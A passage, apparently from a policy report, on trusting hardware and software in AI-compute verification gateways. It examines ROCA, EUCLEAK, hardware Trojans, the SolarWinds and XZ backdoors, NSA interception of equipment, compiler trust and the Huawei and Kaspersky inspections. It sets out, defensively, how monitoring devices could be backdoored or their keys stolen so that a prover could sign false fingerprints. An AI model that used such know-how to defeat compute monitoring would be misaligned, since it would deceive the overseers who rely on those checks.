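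The FCC had applied a similar reciprocity rule for decades, until it began accepting laboratories in other countries in 2015. Reciprocity is mainly a trade principle. If China signed an agreement to recognise US laboratories, a privately owned laboratory in Shenzhen could become acceptable again, although the Chinese government would have as much power over its staff as before. In 2025 the FCC had considered a rule to address that power by excluding companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary.

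The US Cyber Trust Mark is a different kind of certification, a voluntary security label for internet-connected consumer devices such as baby monitors. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, a US safety-testing firm, as the label's lead administrator. UL was to recommend the tests that products would have to pass. In 2025 the FCC opened an inquiry into UL's ties to China, where the firm had laboratories and a joint venture with a state-owned inspection company. UL gave up the role in December 2025, before the FCC had announced any findings.

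UL's case shows how far suspicion about ownership can spread. The large Western testing companies all have laboratories in China, because factories there make most of the devices. A rule excluding every company with business there would leave few experienced testers.

### How good are the arguments for nationality rules?

The best argument for excluding laboratories by nationality is that their governments can compel them to help. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A laboratory might pass on confidential designs or keep quiet about a weakness, and the customer would probably never find out. Carr warned that untrustworthy laboratories could let insecure equipment into the country, disrupt networks or steal intellectual property.

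The FCC has published much less evidence that any of this has happened. Its 2025 rule relied on lists that other US agencies had drawn up for their own purposes. One lists companies linked to forced labour in Xinjiang, which is a good reason not to trade with them but does little to show whether their tests are accurate. When the FCC finds bad tests, it can act without considering nationality. In June 2026, it began proceedings against a laboratory that had apparently submitted false results deliberately and repeatedly (FCC, 2026).

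The absence of known bad tests is only weak evidence that the laboratories are honest, because a laboratory could copy a confidential design without changing the test results. But it does affect how much a government should pay for protection, and these rules are expensive. If the total number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to test more than five times as many as they did in 2025. *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who expect higher costs and disrupted supply chains. These experts have an obvious interest in the matter, but the figures make higher costs likely, at least at first. Law360's *FCC Urged To Revise Test Rule Language* reports that a US trade group for laboratories had also asked the FCC to word one of its planned rules narrowly.

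China could also retaliate. It already denies US laboratories equal treatment, so it has little left to withdraw in this field, but it could create difficulties for American companies in other ways.

Ownership rules are also easy to evade in the cases where they are most needed. Crypto AG's nominal owner was a law firm that did not know about the CIA, so Crypto AG's managers could have filled in an FCC-style declaration without naming the agency, and most of them would have believed it. The 5% reporting rule would probably catch a state-owned company that invested openly, but it is unlikely to catch an intelligence service that had planned for questions about ownership. A location rule is harder to evade, but it would not exclude a laboratory in a friendly country with a hidden owner.

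For ordinary electronics, the United States can decide that the extra protection is worth the cost, because it only needs to satisfy itself. If it shared an AI monitoring device with a rival such as China, each country could use the same argument to exclude every laboratory that the other's government could compel. Neither would then accept a certificate based on the other's tests, so each would want its own laboratory to examine the device, with access to the same designs.

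## What laboratories miss: certified chips with flaws and hidden circuits

Rules about who may own a laboratory do not address flaws that honest laboratories miss. Two well-documented examples, ROCA and EUCLEAK, affected security chips sold by the German company Infineon. Governments put these chips in identity cards and passports, and computer makers use them to guard encryption keys. Laboratories had examined the chips at some of the highest Common Criteria levels, but outsiders found both flaws without seeing the source code.

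### ROCA: prime numbers with a pattern

The RSA method of encryption and signing, which shares its name with the company the NSA paid to use Dual EC, depends on two large prime numbers. The key's owner keeps the primes secret and publishes their product. Anyone who can work out the primes from this product can forge the owner's signatures and read messages meant for the owner. If the primes are large and random, working them out takes far too long to be practical.

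*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that Infineon's software library picked its primes from a much smaller pool than it should have. Every prime had the form p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M), where M is a fixed product of small primes and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. Only k and a differ between keys of the same length. Each prime in a 512-bit key should have about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, but the library could produce only about 2⁹⁹. The researchers think Infineon took this shortcut to create keys faster, because small chips take a long time to find random primes.

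The pattern also shows up in the public product. Suppose M is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Powers of 65537 leave only 12 remainders when divided by 210, while ordinary large primes can leave 48. If the library generates the primes 227 and 499, their remainders are 17 and 79, both among the 12. Their public product, 113,273, leaves 83, which is also among the 12 because multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537. With such a small M, a quarter of ordinary keys would match by chance. With the real M for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2¹⁵⁴, so a laptop can recognise a weak key in microseconds from its public part alone.

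To break a key, the attacker guesses part of the pattern and then uses a known method for recovering a prime from about half of its bits. In the worst case, breaking a 2048-bit key takes about 100 years on one processor core, or just over five weeks on a thousand cores.

The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012, and the researchers estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of them. In a sample of 130,152 Estonian citizens, 55% had weak keys on their identity cards. Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017) reported that Slovak and Spanish cards might be vulnerable too.

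The researchers, most at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, worked only from keys that the chips had generated. In earlier research, they had noticed that dividing the keys by small primes left unevenly distributed remainders. A laboratory could have run the same test if someone there had thought of it. Certification may even have encouraged the shortcut, because the US standard FIPS 140-2 requires primes with certain mathematical properties, which is one reason for chip makers to assemble them from parts. Nemec and colleagues also report that Infineon supplied the library as compiled files, without source code, even for certification.

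Entrust (2017) reports that Infineon learned of the flaw in the first week of February 2017, and that the researchers agreed to wait eight months before publishing. The researchers warned Estonia in late August. According to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, the country's former president complained that neither Infineon nor the card maker, Gemalto, had warned Estonia. In November, Estonia suspended the digital credentials on up to 760,000 cards until their owners installed an update.

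It is much harder to find out what happened to the security certificates. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) analysed the public documents behind thousands of Common Criteria certificates. It linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 others that referred to those 16, often because one product contained another. A reference does not prove that the referring product was vulnerable. The public records do not show whether a certification body withdrew a certificate or simply let it expire.

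Because of this uncertainty, Estonia's government did not realise that a warning applied to its cards. In June 2017 an Austrian company reported the problem in a memo that went to all EU members. The memo named two card products and the firm that had assembled them, but not the chip's maker. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues found that even their software could not link the products without an expert who understood what they had in common.

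### EUCLEAK: a calculation that takes a revealing amount of time

Infineon's chips also sign messages with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number k and combines it with the owner's permanent private key d. The published signature has two parts, r and s, where s = (h + r × d) ÷ k, calculated with remainders, and h is the hash of the message. Only k and d are secret, so anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d.

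To divide in this kind of arithmetic, Infineon's chips used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and takes the remainder. Its running time depends on the numbers. For example, starting from 17 and 2, the first division leaves a remainder of 1, while 17 and 10 take three divisions, with remainders of 7, 3 and 1. The chips disguised k by first multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too short to hide the differences in timing.

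In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recovered private keys from these differences. He held a probe close to the chip for a few minutes to record its electromagnetic signals and analysed them for about 24 hours. The basic equipment cost around €10,000. He demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5, a popular USB device for logging in to websites.

Roche works for NinjaLab, a small French security company. To understand the YubiKey, he bought a smart card with a similar Infineon chip and loaded his own keys onto it, so that he could compare the signals with secrets he already knew. He soon saw that the time the division took varied, which was surprising in such a sensitive calculation. He took two years, with long breaks, to turn this clue into an attack, and at one point he gave up. A laboratory that noticed the same variation could have missed how serious it was, especially under a deadline.

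The leak existed for about 14 years, during which the chips and the affected part of the library went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. Roche says that laboratories can see the source code during an evaluation. This seems to contradict what Nemec and colleagues reported about ROCA, although the two statements may refer to different stages of certification. If Roche is right, the laboratories had a better chance of finding the leak than he did, but missed it.

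The discovery of ROCA did not lead laboratories to the timing leak either. The M7892, one of the chip models with the flawed RSA library, first received a German certificate in 2012. The German agency BSI was still renewing certificates for that model in 2020, three years after ROCA became public, and the chips still had the timing leak. By then laboratories had good reason to distrust Infineon's library, but fixing one flaw did not ensure that they would find another in a different part of it.

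Roche warned Infineon, BSI and the French cybersecurity agency in April 2024, and Infineon had a working fix by July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI then issued three new certificates for updated versions of Infineon's TPMs, the chips that protect a computer's keys. BSI (2024) describes one of these updates only as "optimizations and bugfixes", so a buyer who read that description would not learn that the previous version could leak its keys. Secorvo (2024), a German security consultancy, noted that most makers of possibly affected products had not said publicly whether those products were vulnerable. Owners of most affected devices cannot update the library and would have to replace the device.

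Roche still recommends using the vulnerable YubiKeys, because a thief would need the device, costly equipment and a lot of skill, while ordinary password theft is much easier. That reasoning would not apply to a gateway in an AI data centre, because the prover would have the gateway in its own building for years and could afford the equipment. With the gateway's private key, the prover could sign false fingerprints that the verifier would accept.

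### How often evaluators notice

All 80 evaluations missed EUCLEAK. If each had had an independent 4% chance of catching it, there would have been a 96% chance that at least one did, so the chance per evaluation was probably very low. This inference is weaker than it would otherwise be because the evaluations were not independent. Janovsky and colleagues observe that the same laboratory usually re-examines a product, so there may have been far fewer than 80 fresh looks at the code.

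EUCLEAK is also famous because everyone missed it. When a laboratory finds a flaw before certification, the maker fixes it and the public rarely hears about it, so nobody outside can calculate what share of flaws the laboratories catch.

Laboratories do catch some problems. *SoK* (2026), in which an evaluator at a US-accredited laboratory surveys failed evaluations, describes setup guides that do not reproduce the tested configuration and encryption options that a product claims to support but never uses. Evaluators find these mismatches between the documents and the device by following the instructions and watching what happens. ROCA and EUCLEAK were harder to catch because the devices did everything their documents described. Evaluators can also overlook cruder weaknesses. The survey mentions a certified PIN-entry device that attackers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking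 a paperclip onto an internal wire.

The best available figures come from Janovsky and colleagues, who compared 5,356 certificates with the US national database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of them, or about 7%. The true share is almost certainly higher, because their software could match only 684 certificates to products in the database, and smart-card makers rarely report their flaws there. About half of the matched products had a known flaw, but that share is probably too high for certified products in general, because products tend to enter the database after someone has reported a problem.

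About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public, but the maker may have fixed them in the certified version, or they may lie outside the part that the laboratory examined. It is often unclear from the documents which explanation applies. In one case, however, the maker took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were already public when the product was certified. In another, the maker left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off.

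Products with higher assurance levels had less severe flaws on average (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but the number of flaws hardly changed with the level (−0.02). These results are only rough evidence because they leave out smart cards and because popular products attract more researchers looking for flaws. They suggest that deeper evaluation helps with the worst mistakes but does not come close to removing them all.

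These figures cover known flaws, most of them presumably accidental. A saboteur would try to avoid the kinds of mistakes evaluators usually look for, so the chance of finding a deliberate weakness is probably even lower.

### Searching for hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan can be even harder to find than a software flaw. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker and colleagues described the Trojan mentioned earlier, which changes a chip's dopants but not its layout. They used it to weaken a random number generator, which still passed the chip's own self-test and NIST's standard statistical tests. Detecting the Trojan would probably have required a more specific analysis, such as a search for repeated outputs.

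Becker and colleagues had assumed that an optical inspection would not show the dopant changes. A year later, Sugawara and colleagues, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), stripped a chip down to the layer just above its transistors and showed that the different dopants could be distinguished with an electron microscope. But photographing this layer took up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

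*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) still described the task as extremely difficult in practice for large, modern chips. It also describes a cheaper approach, looking for a Trojan's effect on signals such as power use, which typically works only if the Trojan is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original design. In a chip with 10 billion transistors, an addition of fewer than about a million could escape notice, and a circuit triggered by one secret number needs far fewer. Designers can add circuits that detect tampering, but a malicious factory could alter those too.

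The most informative public experiment on imaging is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner and colleagues. It used four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations, where smaller numbers mean finer circuits. One team made 40 small changes to the design files so that they no longer matched the finished chips. The other team photographed the chips through the back with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the altered files.

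The software found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that designers combine into a circuit. Experts could check 500 cells by hand. The misses are more worrying, because a saboteur needs only one successful change and leading AI chips have much finer circuits than any of the four. A gateway could use an older generation of chip, which would be easier to inspect.

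Image comparison works best when an altered cell looks different from the original. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how far ordinary cell libraries allow changes that reverse a signal without being visible.

AI could help with inspection, since much of the work is comparing images and tracing circuits, but it could also help attackers. *ATTRITION* (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to choose Trojans that evaded eight published detection methods. Earlier tests had often inserted Trojans at random, which made the detection methods look more effective than they would be against someone trying to evade them.

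### What a matching image leaves open

Imaging destroys the sample, and inspectors need a trusted design file or a chip they already know is clean to compare it with. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, has instead proposed shining infrared light through the back of a chip, which leaves it working. The images are too coarse to show individual transistors, so they can rule out only fairly large additions.

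A chip can match its layout file perfectly and still contain a backdoor, if the designer put the backdoor in the file. To look for one, inspectors would have to check the file against the code in which engineers first described the circuit, and then look for weaknesses in that code. Baker and colleagues list the first step, matching a scanned layout to the design code, as an unsolved research problem for AI verification.

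Imaging would not have revealed ROCA or EUCLEAK either. Both flaws were in the software library, so a chip that matched its design file exactly could still have produced weak keys or leaked them.

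## Backdoors added after evaluation: SolarWinds, XZ Utils and intercepted equipment

Even a laboratory that missed nothing could vouch only for the product it examined. The customer may receive a different one, because someone can alter software while the maker compiles or packages it, or hardware while it is in transit.

### SolarWinds: clean source code, corrupted build

The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service used Orion updates to break into US government agencies and companies. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, dates the intrusion at SolarWinds itself to as early as January 2019.

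Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build server compiles it into the program that customers run. The intruder at Juniper had changed the source code, but the SolarWinds intruders left the stored code alone, so anyone who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. According to *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, the intruders put a program on the build server that waited for Orion to start compiling. It swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original after compilation. It also checked that the file was the one it expected, because a failed build would have made the developers investigate.

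SolarWinds produced the altered file itself and signed it, as it signed every build, so the signature was genuine. The SANS Internet Storm Center noted that the file carried the company's own signature and came from its usual update site.

CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued early on with other US agencies, described about 18,000 customers as affected. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* explains that this was the maximum number of customers who had downloaded the backdoored versions. Some never installed them, so the number of installations is lower, but unknown. Others ran them on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor. The company has an interest in a low figure, but CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack* reports a similar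 White House count of about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies. The attackers left more than 99% of the downloaders alone, which gave them fewer chances of being noticed.

The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in to its own network. In late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes, which the employee had not done. Mandia (2021), who ran FireEye, told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* that over 100 people then worked on the investigation almost around the clock. After running out of other leads, they took apart the Orion software and found the backdoor, and FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December. The Record reports Mandia saying that the company had examined 4,000 executable files and millions of lines of code. He doubted that anyone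 would have looked so hard at trusted software without the earlier evidence of a break-in.

Orion had a security certificate. CCN's *Certification Report* (2019), from Spain's certification body, approved one version of it at level 2, and SolarWinds (2019) announced that the Pentagon had added the same suite to its list of approved products. The intruders may already have been in the company's network on both occasions:

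| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | A Spanish laboratory finishes examining Orion |
| January 2019 | Earliest date given for the intrusion |
| February 2019 | Spain's certification body issues its report |
| August 2019 | SolarWinds announces the Pentagon's approval |
| October 2019 | The intruders test whether they can insert code into a build |
| March–June 2020 | SolarWinds releases the backdoored versions |
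| December 2020 | FireEye finds the backdoor |

The certificate covered version 2017.3.5 of the Orion platform, while SolarWinds (2021) lists one backdoored version from the 2019.4 series and two from 2020.2. Customers who installed updates were therefore running versions the certificate did not cover before anyone tampered with the software. The Spanish report required users to switch off the check for updates, because an update might install a version that nobody had evaluated. A customer who stayed on the certified version would have avoided the backdoor but missed every later security fix.

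A deeper evaluation that included an inspection of the developer's site might not have helped, because the inspection would have come before the first known intrusion. Certification is also too slow to keep up with updates. Dutch certifiers approved a later version in August 2021 (Cater, 2021, *Certification Report SolarWinds Orion Suite for Federal Government V4.1*). The laboratory finished its next evaluation in April 2024, according to NSCIB, the Dutch certification scheme.

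### XZ Utils: a trusted volunteer

XZ Utils is a free set of data-compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following spring, accounts with almost no other online history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

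The backdoor appeared in two releases, in late February and early March 2024. Developers keep the source code in a public repository, which records every change, and package each release as an archive for download. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) showed that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as damaged or compressed test files. Only the archives contained the instruction that unpacked this code and added it to the program. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), looking at the repository revealed nothing amiss.

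A difference between XZ's repository and its release archive was not suspicious in itself, because projects like XZ routinely add automatically generated build scripts to their archives so that users need fewer tools to compile the program. An evaluator who read every line of the repository would have examined a different program from the one that users of the archive received. A certificate based on that reading would have become inaccurate when Jia Tan packaged the release.

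The signature gave no protection here either. Liguori (2024) replied to Freund's report 37 minutes later, in *Re*, and warned against trusting even the project's older archives because the culprit clearly had access to the signing key. Freund thought it less likely that someone had hijacked the developer's computer, since the developer had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for errors that the backdoor caused.

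Andres Freund, a software engineer who does not specialise in security, had noticed that remote logins to a test version of Linux were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. The backdoor caused the delay by searching the login program's memory for the function it was built to replace. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, when the backdoored releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. A more efficient search might have let the backdoor spread to stable versions, so we can infer little from this discovery about how often such attacks are caught.

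### Equipment intercepted on the way to the customer

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA altered hardware after it left an honest supplier. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency intercepted shipments of servers and network equipment and sent them to a secret location. Staff opened the packages, installed implants that could later contact the agency, repacked the devices and put them back in the post. The newsletter describes these operations as among the most productive carried out by the unit responsible.

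One set of devices was meant for the internet backbone of Syria's state telecommunications company. Several months later, an implant in the equipment contacted the NSA. The agency found that the country's mobile phone network used the same equipment, and began collecting records of who called whom and where they were. It then used this access to reach other mobile networks in the region. An NSA briefing (2013) describes another interception, which a joint team carried out overseas after the agency discovered plans for a classified internet-telephone network.

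Photographs published in May 2014 showed NSA employees opening a box from Cisco, a US maker of network equipment. Cisco's general counsel replied in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy* that the company did not work with any government to weaken its products, and asked governments not to interfere with lawful deliveries. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in a letter (reported in Scuiletti 2014, *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*). He also called for international rules against tampering with supply chains, according to Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes*.

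Cisco's denial, even if entirely true, would not have helped a customer whose router the NSA had opened. Cisco could offer little technical advice. Its *Customer Recommendations* points out that the leaked document did not identify particular products or explain how the implants worked, and advises customers to watch their devices for unexpected traffic. Schneier (2015) reports in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco later shipped some equipment to fake addresses. This makes it harder to pick out a target's package, but an agency that can read the order may still know where the package is going.

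In these cases a certificate would have become inaccurate during transport, even if the maker had followed every approved delivery procedure. Something milder has already happened to AI hardware. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch chips being diverted illegally to China. A tracker that helps enforce export rules is very different from a wiretap, but a government that finds one has reason to wonder whether anything else was hidden in the shipment.

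### Compiling the program again

A reproducible build is a way of compiling software so that anyone with the source code can produce an identical program and compare it with the distributed copy. Developers must first remove details that vary between builds, such as the date and folder names, which compilers often insert. After that, a mismatch of even one bit needs an explanation.

This check would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. An outsider who compiled the stored source code on a clean computer would have got a program without the backdoor. But Orion's customers did not have the source code, so only someone SolarWinds trusted with it could have done the check. The company now compiles its software in three separate environments, each with different login details, and compares the results. An intruder would have to corrupt all three in the same way to avoid detection, although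 a dishonest vendor could still order its staff to do that.

Two people who compiled the bad XZ archive under the same conditions could have obtained identical backdoored programs. To detect the backdoor by rebuilding, they would have needed to start from the public repository or account for every difference between it and the archive. Freund found that the malicious script ran only when someone was building a package for one of the main Linux formats, so an investigator who compiled the archive by hand would have got a clean program.

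Reproducible builds are now practical for a great deal of software. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale? Yes* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) reports rebuilding more than 700,000 packages from six years of a large free-software collection. Between 69% and 91% of the packages in each snapshot came out identical, and the share tended to rise over time. About 15% of the failures involved a date that the build had inserted. For a small monitoring device, two states could reasonably insist on 100%, because any difference they tolerated could be used to hide a backdoor.

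### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

Everyone who rebuilds a program may be using the same compiler, and that compiler could be adding a backdoor. A compiler is itself a program, usually compiled by an earlier version of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden functions. It added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and it added both hidden functions to every new copy of the compiler it compiled.

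The attacker can then delete the hidden functions from the compiler's source code. The existing compiler will still add them to each new version it compiles, and the login program's source code will look clean as well. If two rival states each compile the login program with this compiler, they will get identical programs that both contain the backdoor.

David Wheeler, a US computer scientist, published a test for compiler backdoors, called diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. The test requires the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from an independent source.

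1. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces an intermediate compiler. Its instructions differ from the suspect's, because the second compiler translates code in its own way, but it should do the same job.
2. The tester uses the intermediate compiler to compile the same source code again. The result should be identical to the suspect compiler, bit for bit, if the suspect was made by compiling its own source code.

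If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's hidden functions, the final copy will not match it, because those functions were never in the source code and the second compiler did not add them. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC. One was a compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted, and the test exposed it.

The test works only if the second compiler does not contain the same trap. That compiler can be slow, or even have backdoors aimed at other programs, as long as it translates this source code faithfully. Compilation must also be repeatable, and the computer that runs the test must not interfere. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so a backdoor in the source code itself would pass.

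This assumption suits rival states unusually well, because each can run the test at home with a compiler it wrote itself, without trusting the other's compiler or result. But it is hard to find a second tool for everything. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway uses field-programmable gate arrays, and the software that turns a design into settings for these chips usually comes from the chip's maker. For many of the larger chips, there may be no independent alternative to test it with.

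### Logs, shared signatures and spot checks

A supplier could also send a clean version to the inspectors and a corrupted one to a single customer, much as Philips built a special cipher machine for Turkey. A public log of software releases makes this harder. The maker adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read and from which nobody can secretly remove an entry. The customer's device rejects any update whose hash is missing.

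Attackers have singled out customers this way. In 2025 a group that researchers think was working for the Chinese state broke into the company hosting the website of Notepad++, a popular text editor, and sent selected users to malicious updates. Older versions of the program did not check updates strictly enough to refuse them. If users' devices had refused any update missing from a public log, the attackers would have had to list their version there, where someone might have examined it. But a log would have recorded the SolarWinds and XZ backdoors as ordinary releases, since everyone received the same files.

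Requiring several parties to sign each update would have made the XZ attack somewhat harder, since Jia Tan could publish a release alone. But a second signer who only checked that the archive came from Jia Tan would have approved it. Signatures protect much better if each signer compiles the program independently and signs only if the results match. For a shared gateway, each state could hold a signing key, and the device would accept an update only if both had signed it.

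If both states had to sign every update, either could block an urgent repair, whether out of caution or because it was using the weakness. Giving a third party a key and accepting any two of the three signatures would break such a deadlock. But it would also let the third party and one state install whatever they liked on the other's equipment, and a third party that seems neutral may secretly work with one side, as Crypto AG did with the CIA and West German intelligence. Two states that distrust each other this much should probably accept the deadlocks and agree in advance to disconnect any device they cannot repair.

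None of these measures detects an implant soldered into a router. To find one, inspectors have to compare the delivered units with a unit they know is clean. Suppose a state receives 200 gateways and thoroughly inspects 20 chosen at random. If someone altered 20 gateways, the inspectors have about an 89% chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance is only 10% if one was altered. The NSA's Syrian operation suggests that one well-placed device can be enough.

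The buyer can improve these odds by ordering spare units and choosing at random, after delivery, which ones to install and where. An interceptor then cannot know which device will be installed in the important position, and has to alter many to be confident of success. Inspectors can also compare the software on every unit, as long as they read the memory chips with their own equipment instead of relying on each device's report of its contents. Hardware changes are harder to rule out because inspectors cannot take apart the units that go into service.

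## Suppliers asked to prove they have no backdoor: Huawei, Kaspersky and Nvidia

An honest supplier struggles to show that its equipment contains nothing hidden, for much the same reason that inspectors struggle to find an implant. Huawei, Kaspersky and Nvidia have each faced suspicion from a foreign government. Huawei let engineers with British security clearances examine its telecoms equipment for a decade. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, moved data to Switzerland and let visitors inspect its source code. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the leading AI chips, mainly issued denials. None of the three governments published evidence of a deliberate backdoor, but Britain still excluded Huawei, the United States excluded Kaspersky, and China discouraged purchases of the Nvidia chip it suspected.

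### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

In 2010 Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Its staff were Huawei employees with British security clearances. They studied the source code of products that British phone companies used and reported weaknesses to those companies and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

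From 2014 a board supervised the centre. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from the government and the telecoms industry. The Banbury engineers worked on Huawei's code year after year and could follow up anything that looked odd, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory has a single version to certify.

Huawei paid the people who judged it, so the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could act independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audit found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. The harsh published verdicts are probably better evidence of independence than the audit.

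The early verdicts were favourable. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board advised the government that the centre had provided assurance that any risks from Huawei's equipment "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board could provide "only limited assurance" of this. It added that the new concerns had come to light because the oversight was working properly.

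One reason for the change was that the centre could not compile Huawei's source code into the same programs that British networks were running. In 2018 the board reported that flaws in Huawei's build process prevented this at scale. After about eight years of studying Huawei's code, the centre could not be confident that it was the code British networks used.

In March 2019 the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). In the software for one type of mobile base station, for example, the engineers found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, the free encryption library. If someone discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's programmers would have to find and repair every affected copy.

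The board also became more pessimistic about the future. Its 2020 report, quoted by IT World Canada, offered only limited assurance that the risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) acknowledged progress on matching source code to programs and on replacing circuit boards that contained an outdated component, but it saw no overall improvement during 2020 towards the quality that the NCSC expected.

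The 2019 report said that British officials did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further in a company statement (Huawei, 2019), saying the report confirmed that backdoors in Huawei's technology did not exist. But the report left open whether there were other defects the centre had not found. West German intelligence had wanted the weaknesses in Crypto AG's ciphers to look like mistakes, and a deliberate flaw in Huawei's software could have gone unnoticed among the many accidental ones. An attacker might not have needed a deliberate flaw, since the accidental ones could serve just as well.

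Huawei's openness also hurt its reputation in a way that Ericsson and Nokia avoided. Nobody published comparable reports on their software, so outsiders could not tell how much worse Huawei's was.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei anyway

The board's criticisms were already public when the British government decided in January 2020 that Huawei could still supply part of the country's 5G networks. The government barred the company from the most sensitive parts and capped its share of the rest at 35%. In July it reversed this decision, banning phone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordering them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

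The laboratory had not found a backdoor in the meantime, but US export policy had changed. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and the NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to switch to components in which Britain could not have enough confidence. The laboratory's knowledge of the existing equipment would have been much less useful for judging its replacements.

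Distrust of the Chinese state mattered too. British officials had already classified Huawei as a high-risk supplier, and the United States had pressed its allies to exclude the company. The Banbury engineers could not have resolved this distrust. IT World Canada notes that the board did not address allegations that Chinese law could force Huawei to help the country's intelligence agencies.

Two states that relied on a jointly examined AI monitoring device could face the same problem. If either state, or a third country, cut off the supply of a chip used in the device, the maker would have to redesign the device and the states would have to repeat much of their examination. They could protect themselves by first buying enough spare parts to last the whole agreement.

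### Kaspersky's move to Switzerland

Antivirus software needs many of the powers a spy would want. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach every file. It sends suspicious files to its maker for analysis and receives new instructions from the maker every day.

The US government told its agencies to stop using Kaspersky's products in 2017. Mayer Brown's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* (2024) cites press reports from that time that Russian hackers had used the software to steal classified material from an NSA contractor's computer. Kaspersky replied that its software had detected NSA hacking tools on the computer as malware and routinely uploaded them, and that the company had then deleted its copy. Even if this account is true, the product's ordinary functions delivered secret American files to a Russian company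 without any backdoor.

Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. From 2018 it moved the processing of some customers' data to Zurich. It also opened review centres, first in Zurich and later in cities such as Madrid and São Paulo, where governments and business customers could read its source code, updates and detection rules. Visitors could also compile the code and compare the result with the program Kaspersky distributed, the same kind of comparison that Huawei's poor build process had made so difficult.

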